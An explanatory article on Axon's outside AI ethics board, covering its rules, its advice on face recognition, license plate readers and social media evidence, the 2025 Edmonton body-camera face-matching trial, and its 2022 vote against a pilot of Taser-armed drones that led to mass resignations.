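# Axon's AI Ethics Board and its 2022 mass resignation

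## How the board was set up and what rules it worked under

Axon's AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board was a panel of outside experts that advised Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, on the ethics of new police technology from April 2018 to June 2022. It could not block a product. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law, staffed the board and drafted its reports. The board ended after Axon announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use against school shootings. Nine of the twelve members resigned, giving their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

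### Why Axon wanted outside advice

Axon was called Taser International until 2017. Its Taser weapon uses compressed nitrogen to fire barbed probes, then sends a current through them that makes a person's muscles contract involuntarily. About 94 percent of American police agencies issue Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by the nine former board members and Policing Project staff. Axon is also the country's largest producer of body cameras, and it runs Evidence.com, an online service for storing police video and files. When it announced the board, Axon reported having more than 18,000 law enforcement customers in over 100 countries (Axon, 2018).

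By then body cameras were getting cheaper and Axon was turning to subscription software for police forces, according to the introduction to a Michigan Public interview with Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive (*Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology*, 2018). In 2017 Axon had bought two teams to work on AI. Its stated goal was to rid officers of paperwork, but departments with Axon cameras could also add face recognition much as they would install a software update, according to an April 2018 Washington Post article reposted by the video-analysis company BriefCam. Smith told the Post that Axon was not building such a system but had it "under active consideration".

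Smith explained the board's purpose at an Axon conference that year, which Police1 covered in *With great power comes great responsibility*, an article sponsored by the company. His model was the Human Genome Project of the 1990s. While newspapers worried about designer babies, the government institute behind the project had founded a programme to study its ethical, legal and social implications. Smith thought that public hostility would otherwise have stopped genome sequencing, and feared that AI too "could die an early death" if people became frightened and state legislatures outlawed it. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief who was president of the Police Foundation, helped to start the board and ran its first meeting.

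The board was partly a way to keep public opinion and state legislatures from closing a market to Axon. A company that fears a backlash has good reason to listen to early warnings, but also to value an ethics board for the reassurance it gives.

### The open letter and the people who declined

On 26 April 2018, the day the board first met, 42 organizations wrote to its members. The organizers, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon’s Police Technology* (2018), included the conference itself, the technology nonprofit Upturn and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. The American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also signed. The signatories made four demands in the text that EFF (2018) published:

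- The board should treat some products as unethical whatever the safeguards, above all real-time face recognition on live body camera video. The signatories argued that it would discourage people from speaking and gathering, especially at protests. It would also mistake some innocent people for suspects, with errors likely to differ by race and gender, and it could lead officers to use more force than a situation needed.
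- People from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence, should be at the centre of the board's deliberations. A process without them "will have no legitimacy".
- Axon should limit what its customers do. Its contracts could forbid unethical uses and allow it to withdraw a product, and it could refuse to sell a feature to any agency that lacked enforceable public safeguards.
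- The board should review all of Axon's digital products, including Evidence.com and Axon Citizen, a tool through which residents send tips and evidence to the police.

Smith told NPR, in the interview that Michigan Public carried, that Axon agreed "philosophically" with the issues raised, but that it was counterproductive to call a technology unethical and say no one should ever develop it. Some police forces abuse batons and guns, Smith said, but police still need them. The two sides disagreed about how to judge a technology as much as about face recognition. The signatories believed no safeguard could make this product acceptable, while Smith wanted to weigh benefits against risks every time. The board later adopted a procedure like the one Smith wanted, though it could still end in a refusal.

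Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join the board. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) acknowledged that most of them declined. Some declined partly because Axon required members to sign non-disclosure agreements, and others doubted that the board would have any power. Laura Moy of the Georgetown centre said in Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns* (2018) that it was hard to tell whether the board would have "power to limit the development of Axon's products". Jeremy Gillula, EFF's technology policy director, joined in a personal capacity, and EFF noted that Gillula had no part in writing or reviewing the letter.

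The board replied in its first report that it regretted the absences, because the people who declined had knowledge it needed. It disagreed with the criticism of the non-disclosure agreements, writing that they had encouraged Axon's employees to talk openly and had not stopped members from speaking publicly about the company. Jennifer Lynch, EFF's surveillance litigation director, later served on the board and was among the members who resigned in 2022.

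### Members, pay and confidentiality

Axon picked the first eight members, with some consultation among them. Axon (2019) announced three more in March 2019: Mecole Jordan, who led a coalition of community and religious organizations; Christy Lopez of Georgetown's law school; and Kathleen O'Toole, who had led the police in Seattle and Boston. Four of the eleven had run police forces: O'Toole, Bueermann, Vera Bumpers of the Houston Metro Police Department and Walter McNeil, a Florida sheriff. The other five original members were Barry Friedman, the law professor who directs the Policing Project; Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist; Gillula and Tracy Ann Kosa, who both worked on privacy; and Miles Brundage, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The board said it had "at least one member from affected communities", which did little to meet the letter's second demand, and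 conceded that it was not as diverse as it should be.

By 2019, sitting members were suggesting and ratifying new members. This gave Axon less control over the membership, but some members worried that the board would keep choosing people like its existing members, and they began to work out a more orderly nomination process. In 2020 the board added the law professor Danielle Citron, the engineer Wael Abd-Almageed, the Texas justice advocate Chris Harris and the former Seattle police chief Carmen Best, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. In early 2021 it added Charlie Beck, who had led the Los Angeles police; Warren Stanley, who had led the California Highway Patrol; and two members from the United Kingdom, Rebekah Delsol and Giles Herdale.

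Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, for a yearly total of up to $15,000, and covered travel. Some members refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity; the board did not ask which members did either. Axon also asked the Policing Project to staff the board, partly because members doubted the meetings were making enough progress, and paid it $20,000 towards that work and the first report. The project's staff drafted agendas, led discussions and, when they could, reviewed Axon's briefing materials beforehand. Friedman therefore sat on the board while directing the centre Axon was paying to staff it. Axon told the other members about the arrangement, and none objected.

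The payments are an obvious place to look for influence, but the board's dependence on Axon for information probably mattered more.­

Nearly everything the board knew about unreleased products came from Axon. Members reported that the company had never refused a request for information. In return, they agreed to keep all information and conversations about a product secret while Axon was developing it. They could discuss the technology freely once Axon made it public, but had to stay silent if Axon dropped it.

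Under these terms, outsiders would normally have no way to find out when Axon abandoned an idea on the board's advice. Yet the board thought it did the most good at the earliest stage, before changes to a design became too expensive, and it believed that its advice had already altered which products Axon developed. Gillula said in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* that the board could not force anyone at Axon to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak". But the terms let members speak about a specific product only after Axon had made it public, unless the company agreed to an earlier disclosure. As far as the board knew, Axon agreed every time a reporter's question raised the issue.

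No one had misled the members about their status. Friedman told Route Fifty on the first day that it would have been surprising if the board had the power to block products, and that members did not intend to endorse anything Axon did.

The board and Axon also named two ombudspeople to hear employees' ethical concerns. One was Mike Wagers, an Axon vice president outside the AI team's chain of command, who was also the company's main liaison with the board. The other was Kosa, from the board, who did not work for Axon and had met with employees by 2019. Axon's leadership would decide what to do about any complaint.

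### The operating principles

At its first meeting the board established six operating principles, worded as promises from Axon. The first said that if a new AI application or police technology might carry "substantial ethical risks", Axon would ensure that the board "has an opportunity to discuss its pros and cons", and that Axon would discuss new products with the board "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns".

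This rule required Axon to discuss risky products with the board before launch, but not to wait for a recommendation, follow one, or explain why it rejected one. It set no minimum review period and no penalty for a breach, and it named no one other than Axon to judge whether a product was risky enough to count.

Under the other five principles, Axon promised mostly to disclose information. It would tell the board how outsiders could oversee its tools in use, and would build systems to make this possible. It would explain the logic of its algorithms and how people might misuse them, describe the training data and the steps taken against bias, list every input an algorithm used, and set out its security and privacy measures.

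Axon kept these promises so thoroughly in the first year that its presentations filled much of the first two meetings and left members little time to talk among themselves. Members learned of one product's development only shortly before they were due to discuss it, which they attributed to the rush of briefing a new board. Axon then began sending short videos and other materials before meetings and scheduling discussions around its development timetable. In 2019 the board called Axon "fastidious" about the principles.

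Three years later, former members accused Axon of breaking these principles. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that the principles required Axon to consult the board before announcing the drone plan. The 2019 promise about "launching" a product would not clearly cover announcing one that did not yet exist. The broader promise, which applied whenever Axon was considering a risky technology, better supports Friedman's reading.

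### The product evaluation framework

The operating principles governed what Axon told the board. The board wrote a four-step product evaluation framework for its own deliberations, and it also wanted Axon's engineers to use the framework when the board was not involved.

The first step is to describe a use of the technology without settling the design details. It focuses on a use rather than a device because one device can serve very different purposes. For example, a camera that matches faces might help find a missing person or pick out someone on a wanted list.

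In the second step, reviewers weigh the benefits. They ask what specific problem the product would solve, how large that problem is, and how certain the technology is to help. They also ask whether the benefits would reach everyone evenly and how people might evade the tool. A police department's wish for a tool does not count as a benefit in itself; someone has to name the public safety goal behind it. If reviewers find no meaningful benefit, the process stops. The board reported that some of its discussions ended this way.

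Third, reviewers consider a product's potential harms. They look at whether police could use it in ways other than the one described, and whether it would lead to more stops, tickets, arrests or imprisonment. They also look at what data it collects, who can see the data and how long it is kept. The framework distinguishes bias caused by flaws in the technology, such as unrepresentative training data, from bias caused by unequal use of a technology that works as intended. Reviewers also consider constitutional rights, openness to the public, particular communities' history with the police, and how competitors might respond to Axon's example. The board left out financial costs, leaving them to the agencies and communities that pay them.

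Reviewers consider design only in the fourth step, when they look for features that would increase the benefits and reduce the drawbacks. They may then have to weigh both again.

The framework has no formula for comparing the two sides. The board preferred numbers but often could not get them, and it doubted that any tool could produce clear answers to questions that depended so much on values. Reasonable people could therefore work through the same steps and disagree, as members did over drones in 2022. The procedure did, however, put the burden of showing a benefit on whoever proposed the product.

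The board also reviewed less than the letter's fourth demand called for. Members lacked the time and expertise to vet everything Axon sold, so they concentrated on AI products still under consideration or in development. They received only a short briefing on the Taser 7, for example, and did not deliberate about it.

### The community as customer

Axon sold and marketed its products to police agencies, but the board argued that the company's real customer was the community those agencies serve, and that Axon should design and market its products accordingly. This view shaped the framework, under which a benefit to the police must also benefit public safety. It also informed members' arguments about misuse. In early meetings, Axon maintained that it could not dictate its customers' policies or patrol how they used its products. Members answered that Axon already controlled some aspects of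 use, and they pressed it to build products that are hard to abuse and easy to audit.

The claim is better read as a statement about whom Axon owed consideration. It is untrue as a description of the business, since police agencies choose the products and sign the contracts. Axon did act on the claim. According to the Policing Project, it hired Regina Holloway as its first vice president of community impact. Holloway had been a defence attorney and an investigator of police misconduct in Chicago, and came to Axon from the Policing Project. Axon also built the evaluation framework into its product development and created a community coalition, led by Holloway, to work with product teams. The coalition included education and advocacy leaders from across the country, according to the City of Scottsdale, where Axon has its headquarters.

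These changes let community representatives be heard inside the company, but gave them no more power over decisions than the board had. A foundation that held Axon shares later complained, in a proposal quoted by The Markup, that Axon had sought no meaningful input from the coalition, the vice president or the board before announcing the school drones.

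## Advice on face recognition, license plate readers and social media evidence

Face recognition took up more of the board's first year than any other technology. Axon had no face recognition product to withdraw, and Smith already had doubts about the technology. In August 2018, ten months before the board's report, Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* covered Smith's comments to that effect on an earnings call. The board's advice therefore gave Axon reasons and conditions for a decision it was probably leaning towards anyway.

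### Detection, re-identification and matching

Software can do several things with a face, and Axon treated them differently. Face detection finds faces in an image. Re-identification picks out the same face when it appears again in a video. Face matching, which is what most people mean by face recognition, compares a face with those in a database to identify the person.

Axon was developing detection and re-identification for Redaction Assistant, a tool released in May 2019 that helps police obscure parts of body camera video before making it public. The Axon AI Ethics Board strongly supported this work, because police forces that find redaction too expensive may not release their video. Axon told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product, although it was following the field and doing its own research. The board added in a footnote that Axon could later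 adapt what it learned to other purposes.

To think about matching, the board and Axon employees made up three uses they expected to be relatively uncontroversial. All three were harder than they looked, and the board did not approve or reject any of them.

- An officer could identify a driver who had forgotten their license. This might spare the driver a trip to the station, but nobody knew how often the problem arose. Asking for consent would not settle the matter either, since people stopped by the police may not feel free to refuse.
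- Cameras could look for missing people whose families had added them to the system. A mistake here could mean wrongly ruling out a missing child.
- Cameras could look for a small number of people on a local most-wanted list. A false match could lead an officer to expect violence from an innocent person.

### Why the board said no

The board's main objection was that face matching did not work well enough on body cameras. It considered a claim such as "99% accurate" meaningless without details of the lighting, distance, angle and whether the camera was moving. Software might do very well under ideal conditions, but body cameras rarely record in them.

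A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A false positive matches someone to the wrong person, while a false negative misses someone who is in the database. Making one rarer generally makes the other more common. In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera and ten are on a police list. A loose setting might catch nine of the ten but also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 100 people. A strict setting might flag only one person by mistake but catch just six of the ten. The loose setting gets about 99 percent of faces right, yet roughly 11 in 12 of its alerts are wrong.

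The board thought that how many false matches to accept depended on the use. In a search for a missing person with dementia, checking 100 extra people could be justified by a better chance of finding the person. If police were using a most-wanted list, each of those 100 people might face an armed officer who mistakes them for a dangerous criminal.

Both kinds of error were also more common for people of color than for white people, for women than for men, and for young people than for older people, partly because engineers had trained the software on unrepresentative collections of faces. The board called these disparities "a complete non-starter", because policing already treated racial groups unequally and the software would make this worse.

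The board also refused to endorse any system that police could customize completely. It argued that there were too many agencies with too long a history of using new technology irresponsibly. It wanted vendors to restrict what a product could do at the time of sale, and leaned towards cameras that would check a face once without keeping the image. It wanted communities to make the difficult choices in public, such as which photos the software should search. A database of mugshots limits how many people the software can identify, but it reproduces past inequalities in arrests. Driver's license photos would spread the burden more evenly.

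Most of these objections could weaken as the technology improved. The 2018 open letter had called live face recognition on body cameras unethical whatever the safeguards, but the board left open whether it could ever be justified. It promised to reconsider once the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for everyone, which gave Axon a standard to meet if it wanted to return to the idea.

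### What Axon promised

The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products for body cameras or for its evidence platform, Evidence.com. Smith replied that the company would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025).

The Policing Project's summary page, *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, described the board's request and said Axon "agreed to this and other recommendations". But Smith's sentence was about selling face matching, while the board had asked Axon not to develop it. It also did not mention the evidence platform, where police could in principle run matching on recorded video, and it set no conditions for when "at this time" would end.

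Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a "pause" during which Axon had continued "controlled, lab-based research". That was compatible with Smith's promise. It is less clear whether the research went against the board's request, since the board knew that Axon was doing research and had urged it to spend money on making algorithms work equally well across populations.

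### The Edmonton trial

Smith said in his post that the pause was over. On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face matching on body cameras, and up to 50 officers began using it the next day, according to the police release carried by the Municipal Information Network (2025).

According to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, the software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged under categories such as "violent or assaultive", "armed and dangerous" and "escape risk". A separate list of 724 people with at least one serious criminal warrant brought the total to about 7,000. The combined list was much broader than the "small subset" of wanted people the board had imagined.

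Officers received no alerts during the trial. The software searched for matches when officers switched their cameras to active recording, which they were supposed to do when investigating or answering a call. Trained staff reviewed possible matches later. The police planned to run the trial only in daylight and only until the end of December. They hoped a later version could warn officers of a dangerous person nearby.

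Smith defended the trial as "early-stage field research" and said it was not a product launch. Smith wrote that the technology had become much more accurate and that Edmonton's police already had experience with it. They had been searching mugshots with face recognition software since early 2022, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Smith also said that Axon was drawing on its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it established in 2022, the year the board ended.

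Some of the design follows the board's advice. Axon tunes the software to make false matches very rare, even if that means missing people on the list, and discards any face that does not resemble someone on it. A person must review every possible match. But each agency makes its own list, which leaves police much of the discretion that had worried the board.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should disclose its evaluations, and that such a decision should not be left to police agencies alone and "certainly not" to vendors. Friedman did not object to a pilot as such, but saw none of the transparency and accountability that should come with one. This criticism is fair on the evidence Axon has made public. Smith's post gives no error rates, and Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Equal performance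 was one of the board's two conditions for even reopening the question.

Public scrutiny came late too. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the required privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. The police argued that the rules required them to submit an assessment, not to wait for a response. McLeod disagreed, saying there was "no exception in the act for pilots", as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported. She also warned that the trial might end before her review did, which probably happened, since the review was still going on in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

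Axon had declined to name the supplier of the face recognition model, but that month CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information* (2026) revealed that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, a "critical fault" had also stopped all matching for a week, and the police had asked in January for three more weeks, though it is unclear whether they got them. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which the police commission's chair disputed. She called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme yet seen in Canada, in comments reproduced in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

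The commission's chair expected the police to report on the trial before taking further action. As of December 2026, neither the police nor Axon appears to have published results, so there is no public evidence of how often the system was right.

Axon does not appear to have put face matching on sale since, although in his post Smith anticipated more evaluations, including in the United States. Stanford Law School's *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at which an Axon product manager discussed the lack of face recognition in Fusus, the company's platform for linking cameras. *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026) reports that later that year the company introduced Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to spot possible incidents.

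### License plate readers

Four months after its face recognition report, the board took up license plate readers, which police were already using widely. Its *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) broke a reader down into four functions: capture, compute, catalog and compare. A camera captures images of passing vehicles, and an algorithm computes the characters on each plate. Most systems then catalog the plate with the time and location, and compare it with an alert list of wanted plates. If the plate is on the list, the system notifies an officer.

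Comparing license plates leads to traffic stops. Cataloging them builds a record of where people have driven, including the great majority whom police have no reason to suspect. One company claimed to hold 9 billion plate scans from private sources.

Early mobile license plate readers cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, so most agencies could equip only a few cars. Axon planned to add a reader to its next dashboard camera, which could scan three lanes of traffic at once. Police could then afford to put a reader in every patrol car, and they would store more data as a result.

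The board had little evidence that this would make people safer. One study found that plate readers increased the detection of stolen vehicles by 140 percent, but the few studies of overall crime found no deterrent effect. In Maryland, the American Civil Liberties Union examined more than 29 million scans from the first half of 2012. Only 0.2 percent produced a match, and 97 percent of those matches were for registration or emissions violations, leaving roughly 1,700 for everything else.

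Even so, the board neither endorsed the plan nor asked Axon to stay out of the market. It expected cheap plate readers to spread with or without Axon, and hoped that if a prominent company sold them with safeguards, communities would demand the same from others. This argument is reasonable for plate readers but risky to generalize. Other companies were also selling face recognition, and the board had not treated that as a reason for Axon to do so.

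It made 15 recommendations, some for Axon and others for police and lawmakers. The most consequential were these:

- Police should not acquire or use plate readers without an open, democratic process, and any jurisdiction that allows them should regulate them.
- Alert lists should generally leave out civil infractions, offenses that lead only to a citation, and warrants for unpaid fines and fees. Agencies should also be able to turn off immigration alerts. The board cited reports of a vendor that gave police free readers if they listed drivers with unpaid court debts, then took a 25 percent fee from drivers who paid on the spot.
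- An alert alone should not justify a stop. Officers should check the plate with their own eyes and, if they are looking for the car's owner, check that the driver fits the owner's description. Police had held innocent people at gunpoint after mistaken alerts.
- Axon should work with police to find the shortest workable retention period for scans and make it the default. The board lacked the data to name a figure, but noted that several jurisdictions managed with 30 days or less.
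- The system should record every alert and every search of stored data, and agencies should audit these records regularly. Some officers had used plate data to stalk or harass people.

### Fleet 3 and Axon's plate reader business

Axon agreed to nearly all of the board's recommendations for the new camera, Fleet 3, according to the Policing Project's update on the board's work in 2020. Eight agencies began testing the camera in March 2021, Police Magazine reported.

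The clearest account of the safeguards is an undated statement from Axon to Kentucky legislators about its plate reader system. Users must give a reason for each search and choose an authorized offense category. The system ties each search to a named user, and sharing data with other agencies is off by default. These features closely match what the board wanted on audits and data sharing. Other recommendations depended mostly on people outside Axon. The company cannot hold a public debate on a city's behalf or make an officer look at a plate before pulling someone over. Each agency also controls its own settings, so it can change a cautious default.

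The board's advice changed how Fleet 3 worked but did not slow its spread. In its release on shipping the system, Axon credited the board's report for the safeguards. It also promoted the expansion that had worried the board, calling the system "disruptively affordable" and designed for an agency's entire fleet.

Axon also worked on Fleet 3 with Flock Safety, another plate reader company, according to the product description *Axon Fleet 3*. An audit of Flock was under way when the Policing Project published its 2020 update. Flock later faced months of public anger over abuse of its technology and announced new default retention policies and review processes. According to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, many of these will work only if customers enforce them, which is also a weakness of Axon's settings.

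By 2026 Axon's license plate readers were no longer limited to patrol cars. Its Lightpost reader draws power from streetlights and, combined with Fusus, lets officers track suspect vehicles and build alert lists, according to Stanford Law School. A streetlight reader records everyone who drives past it, day after day, so the retention period matters at least as much as it does for a reader on a patrol car.

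### The social media evidence tool

In 2020 the board also reviewed a tool for handling evidence from social media. The board objected to the proposal, and Axon decided to disconnect the tool from Axon Citizen, the service for tips from residents that the board had been asked to review in the 2018 letter. This was a narrower step than dropping the tool, and closer to the outcome on plate readers than to the pause on face matching.

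The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* covers the board's work that year and appears to be the only annual report the board published. Outsiders therefore have much less information about 2021, the board's last full year, than about the three years before it.

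## The review of Taser-armed drones and the vote against a pilot

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. The board spent more than a year on the proposal. According to Friedman and colleagues, a subcommittee did research, consulted Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board to discuss. Axon eventually agreed that the board would publish a full report on its decision.

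Axon presented ION as a way for police to avoid using their guns. A Taser 7 cartridge reaches at most 25 feet, and officers usually need to be closer to hit someone reliably. A common rule of thumb in policing is that an average person can sprint 21 feet in a second and a half, so an officer within Taser range of someone with a knife has little time to react. Officers in that position often rely on a gun, which they can fire from further away. With ION, a drone would carry the Taser to the person while the officer stayed back.

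Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protest crowds or patrolling the border, did not deserve further discussion. The board focused on the use it found most persuasive, in which approaching an armed person would endanger an officer and the officer might otherwise shoot. It also decided to judge only a pilot program.

The board's own product evaluation framework left design until last. This time members first designed the pilot, with every safeguard they thought it needed, and then voted on whether it should happen. This gave the idea its best chance, since nobody could blame a vote against it on a careless design. The safeguards also mattered because members knew Axon could ignore their advice. In their resignation statement, published by the Policing Project, they wrote that they were "firm about the sorts of controls" a responsible pilot would need if Axon went ahead anyway.

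### The safeguards

Axon had drafted some principles of its own: ION should save lives, people should answer for their decisions to use force, and someone should review every use afterwards. It had also proposed verifying each user's identity and logging everything they did. The board went much further. Its main requirements were:

- ION would never carry a gun or any other weapon designed to kill, and a person would make each decision to fire. An operator could not give it a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun.
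- The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the agency's policy, for example by checking that the suspect was armed.
- Police would need authorization from a legislature, as well as a written policy that banned every use it did not expressly allow. One member thought the written policy was enough.
- Officers would have to try to calm the situation before using force, unless the person posed an imminent threat to others.
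- Officers would have to be at the scene. Unless it was too dangerous, the operator would also need to see both the drone and the suspect before firing.
- The drone would record the whole incident, and the agency would investigate each use and publish a report. Axon would also build a public website with video and basic facts about each case. If local law prohibited this, Axon would not sell ION there.
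- Axon would vet its customers and disable or take back ION if they misused it. One option was to sell ION as a service, so that Axon could cut off access. Axon agreed to limit the pilot to the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The board also wanted independent auditors to check for racial bias in any AI that helped aim the weapon, and it wanted operators to train for wind, obstacles and bystanders.

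The board required high accuracy but set no figures, and it had not yet decided how Axon would take ION back from a customer. Members also agreed they still needed to study when an officer should be allowed to fire. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police force to be reasonable, and courts consider the danger as an officer on the scene would have seen it. An officer who stays out of reach has less reason to fear for their own safety, so rules written for ordinary Tasers might permit too much. Members also worried that people would look less human on a screen, which could make operators quicker to fire.

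The supervisor's lock also had a drawback, because a supervisor would have no time to check anything if someone charged at an officer from 21 feet away. The pilot was therefore better suited to standoffs than to sudden attacks, and ION could save fewer lives than one would expect from its range alone.

### Whether Tasers reduce police force

Some members wanted to know whether police use more force overall once they have Tasers. If they do, an armed drone could add to police violence instead of replacing gunfire. Axon agreed to pay for a literature review by a social scientist. The review that Friedman and colleagues cite, by Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash, is dated December 2022, seven months after the vote. Members may have seen an earlier draft, but Friedman and colleagues do not mention one. The three studies that Doleac and Mikdash treated as evidence of cause and effect had all come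 out by 2019, so members could have known about them when they voted.

The most informative of them is about Chicago. Until March 2010, the city's police issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. They then gave about 400 to patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout. This removes the effect of citywide trends if use of force in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

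For the first two and a half years, access to Tasers increased patrol officers' total use of force by just over 10 percent, although the result was only marginally significant. After the department retrained its officers in late 2012, access reduced total use of force by about 14 percent. Friedman and colleagues link the decline to a change in Axon's training materials in 2012. Ba and Grogger date the new materials to 2010 and 2011, and note that Chicago also bought a new model of Taser around the time of the retraining. These changes affected everyone, so the researchers had no comparison group for isolating their effects.

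Better training is still a plausible explanation. *The impact of training on use of force by police* describes a trial with 1,843 officers in which a new curriculum from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, made officers 8 to 11 percent less likely to use force in a given week.

Ba and Grogger found no significant change in Chicago officers' use of guns either before or after the retraining. They reached the same conclusion in a shorter paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). This was the most awkward finding for Axon's proposal, since the company was offering ION as a substitute for guns. But the estimates are imprecise, because only 733 of the 36,112 incidents in the data involved guns. The best estimate for the period after the retraining was a fall of roughly a third from patrol officers' earlier average, but a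 change of that size could easily have been chance, so the study leaves open whether Tasers replaced some gunfire.

An experiment with the Las Vegas police produced the clearest evidence that Tasers can reduce officers' use of guns. Researchers randomly gave Tasers to half of 64 officers and put all of them through training scenarios. When a suspect's resistance was potentially lethal, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers, according to Ba and Grogger. But the officers knew they were in no danger, which makes it much easier to choose a Taser over a gun.

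A British trial pointed the other way. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports results from a single force, the City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district. For a year from June 2016, the researchers randomly assigned 400 shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force 48 percent more often, and their colleagues on the same shifts 19 percent more often. Across the police force, the increase was 23 percent.

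Hardly any of this force came from Tasers. Officers drew them nine times and fired them twice, according to the University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher worked. The researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon made suspects more aggressive and that officers responded with more force. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, which fits this explanation, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

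The trial randomized shifts but not officers. If the more aggressive officers had signed up for Taser training first, they might have used more force even without Tasers. The increase among their unarmed colleagues is harder to explain this way, although one aggressive officer could draw others into a confrontation. The trial also could not show whether Tasers replace guns, because most British officers do not carry guns. But if the researchers were right about the effect of seeing a weapon, ION could have made matters worse. They recommended keeping Tasers out of sight, which would be very hard to do with a drone hovering in front of someone.

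### The vote

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would put every safeguard in place, and the majority acknowledged that the company was willing to adopt safeguards. WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* reported that a majority had also opposed a pilot when Axon raised the idea the year before, but Friedman and colleagues describe only one vote.

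They do not identify who voted which way. Smith said the former police chiefs on the board had supported the proposal, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022).

In January 2023, the nine members who had resigned published the fullest public account of the arguments. It gives the majority's case about three pages and the minority's one paragraph, and it leaves out product details that Axon had not made public, as the members' confidentiality agreements required. But at least one of the nine must have voted for the pilot, since only eight of the board's twelve members voted against it.

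### The case for a pilot

American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year. The four members who supported the pilot thought that ION could greatly reduce that number. They took the ethical risks seriously, but believed that the safeguards reduced them enough to justify a trial in a few cities. Some of the four considered it particularly important that elected representatives would have to approve any use.

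Their case depended on how many shootings a drone could prevent. According to The Markup, Axon published an estimate in 2023 based on the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings. Axon estimated that police could probably have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of cases. It also estimated that a better handheld Taser with a longer range could prevent about 40 percent of the deaths, and that the two together could prevent up to 72 percent. Axon did not share its method when The Markup asked. Even if the figures are right, the handheld Taser alone could provide more than half of the combined benefit.

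Even if police had been able to use a Taser, it might have failed. Both darts have to hit the person, at least a foot apart, and thick clothing can block the current. *When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019) uses data from police in 12 large American cities, where officers rated Tasers effective 55 to 80 percent of the time. The departments measured effectiveness in different ways, and Axon objected that the data may leave out suspects who give up when they see the weapon.

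The journalists also found 258 cases between 2015 and 2017 in which police killed someone after a Taser had failed. More distance or time would not always have helped. In Burlington, Vermont, officers had almost four hours to plan how to disarm a 76-year-old man who was alone in his apartment with two knives, but the Taser did not subdue him.

If ION worked about as often as handheld Tasers, Axon's 57 percent would fall to between 31 and 46 percent. With over a thousand deaths a year, that could still mean several hundred lives saved, but only if police everywhere had a drone nearby and a supervisor unlocked it in time. The four's argument therefore holds even if Axon's numbers are considerably too high, at least for a mature product in wide use.

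Later evidence also supports their view that Tasers can replace guns. *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck, 2025) examines changes in how strictly federal appeals courts limited police use of Tasers. After courts became stricter, police shot and killed more people.

### The case against

The eight who voted no also took the possible benefit seriously. They objected mainly because many of the safeguards relied on police agencies to enforce them. Rules for Tasers already existed, yet police had used the weapons on young children, people in handcuffs and people who had resisted only verbally. Officers who broke the rules often faced few consequences. Qualified immunity protects officers from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law, and when people do win, the officer's employer almost always pays.

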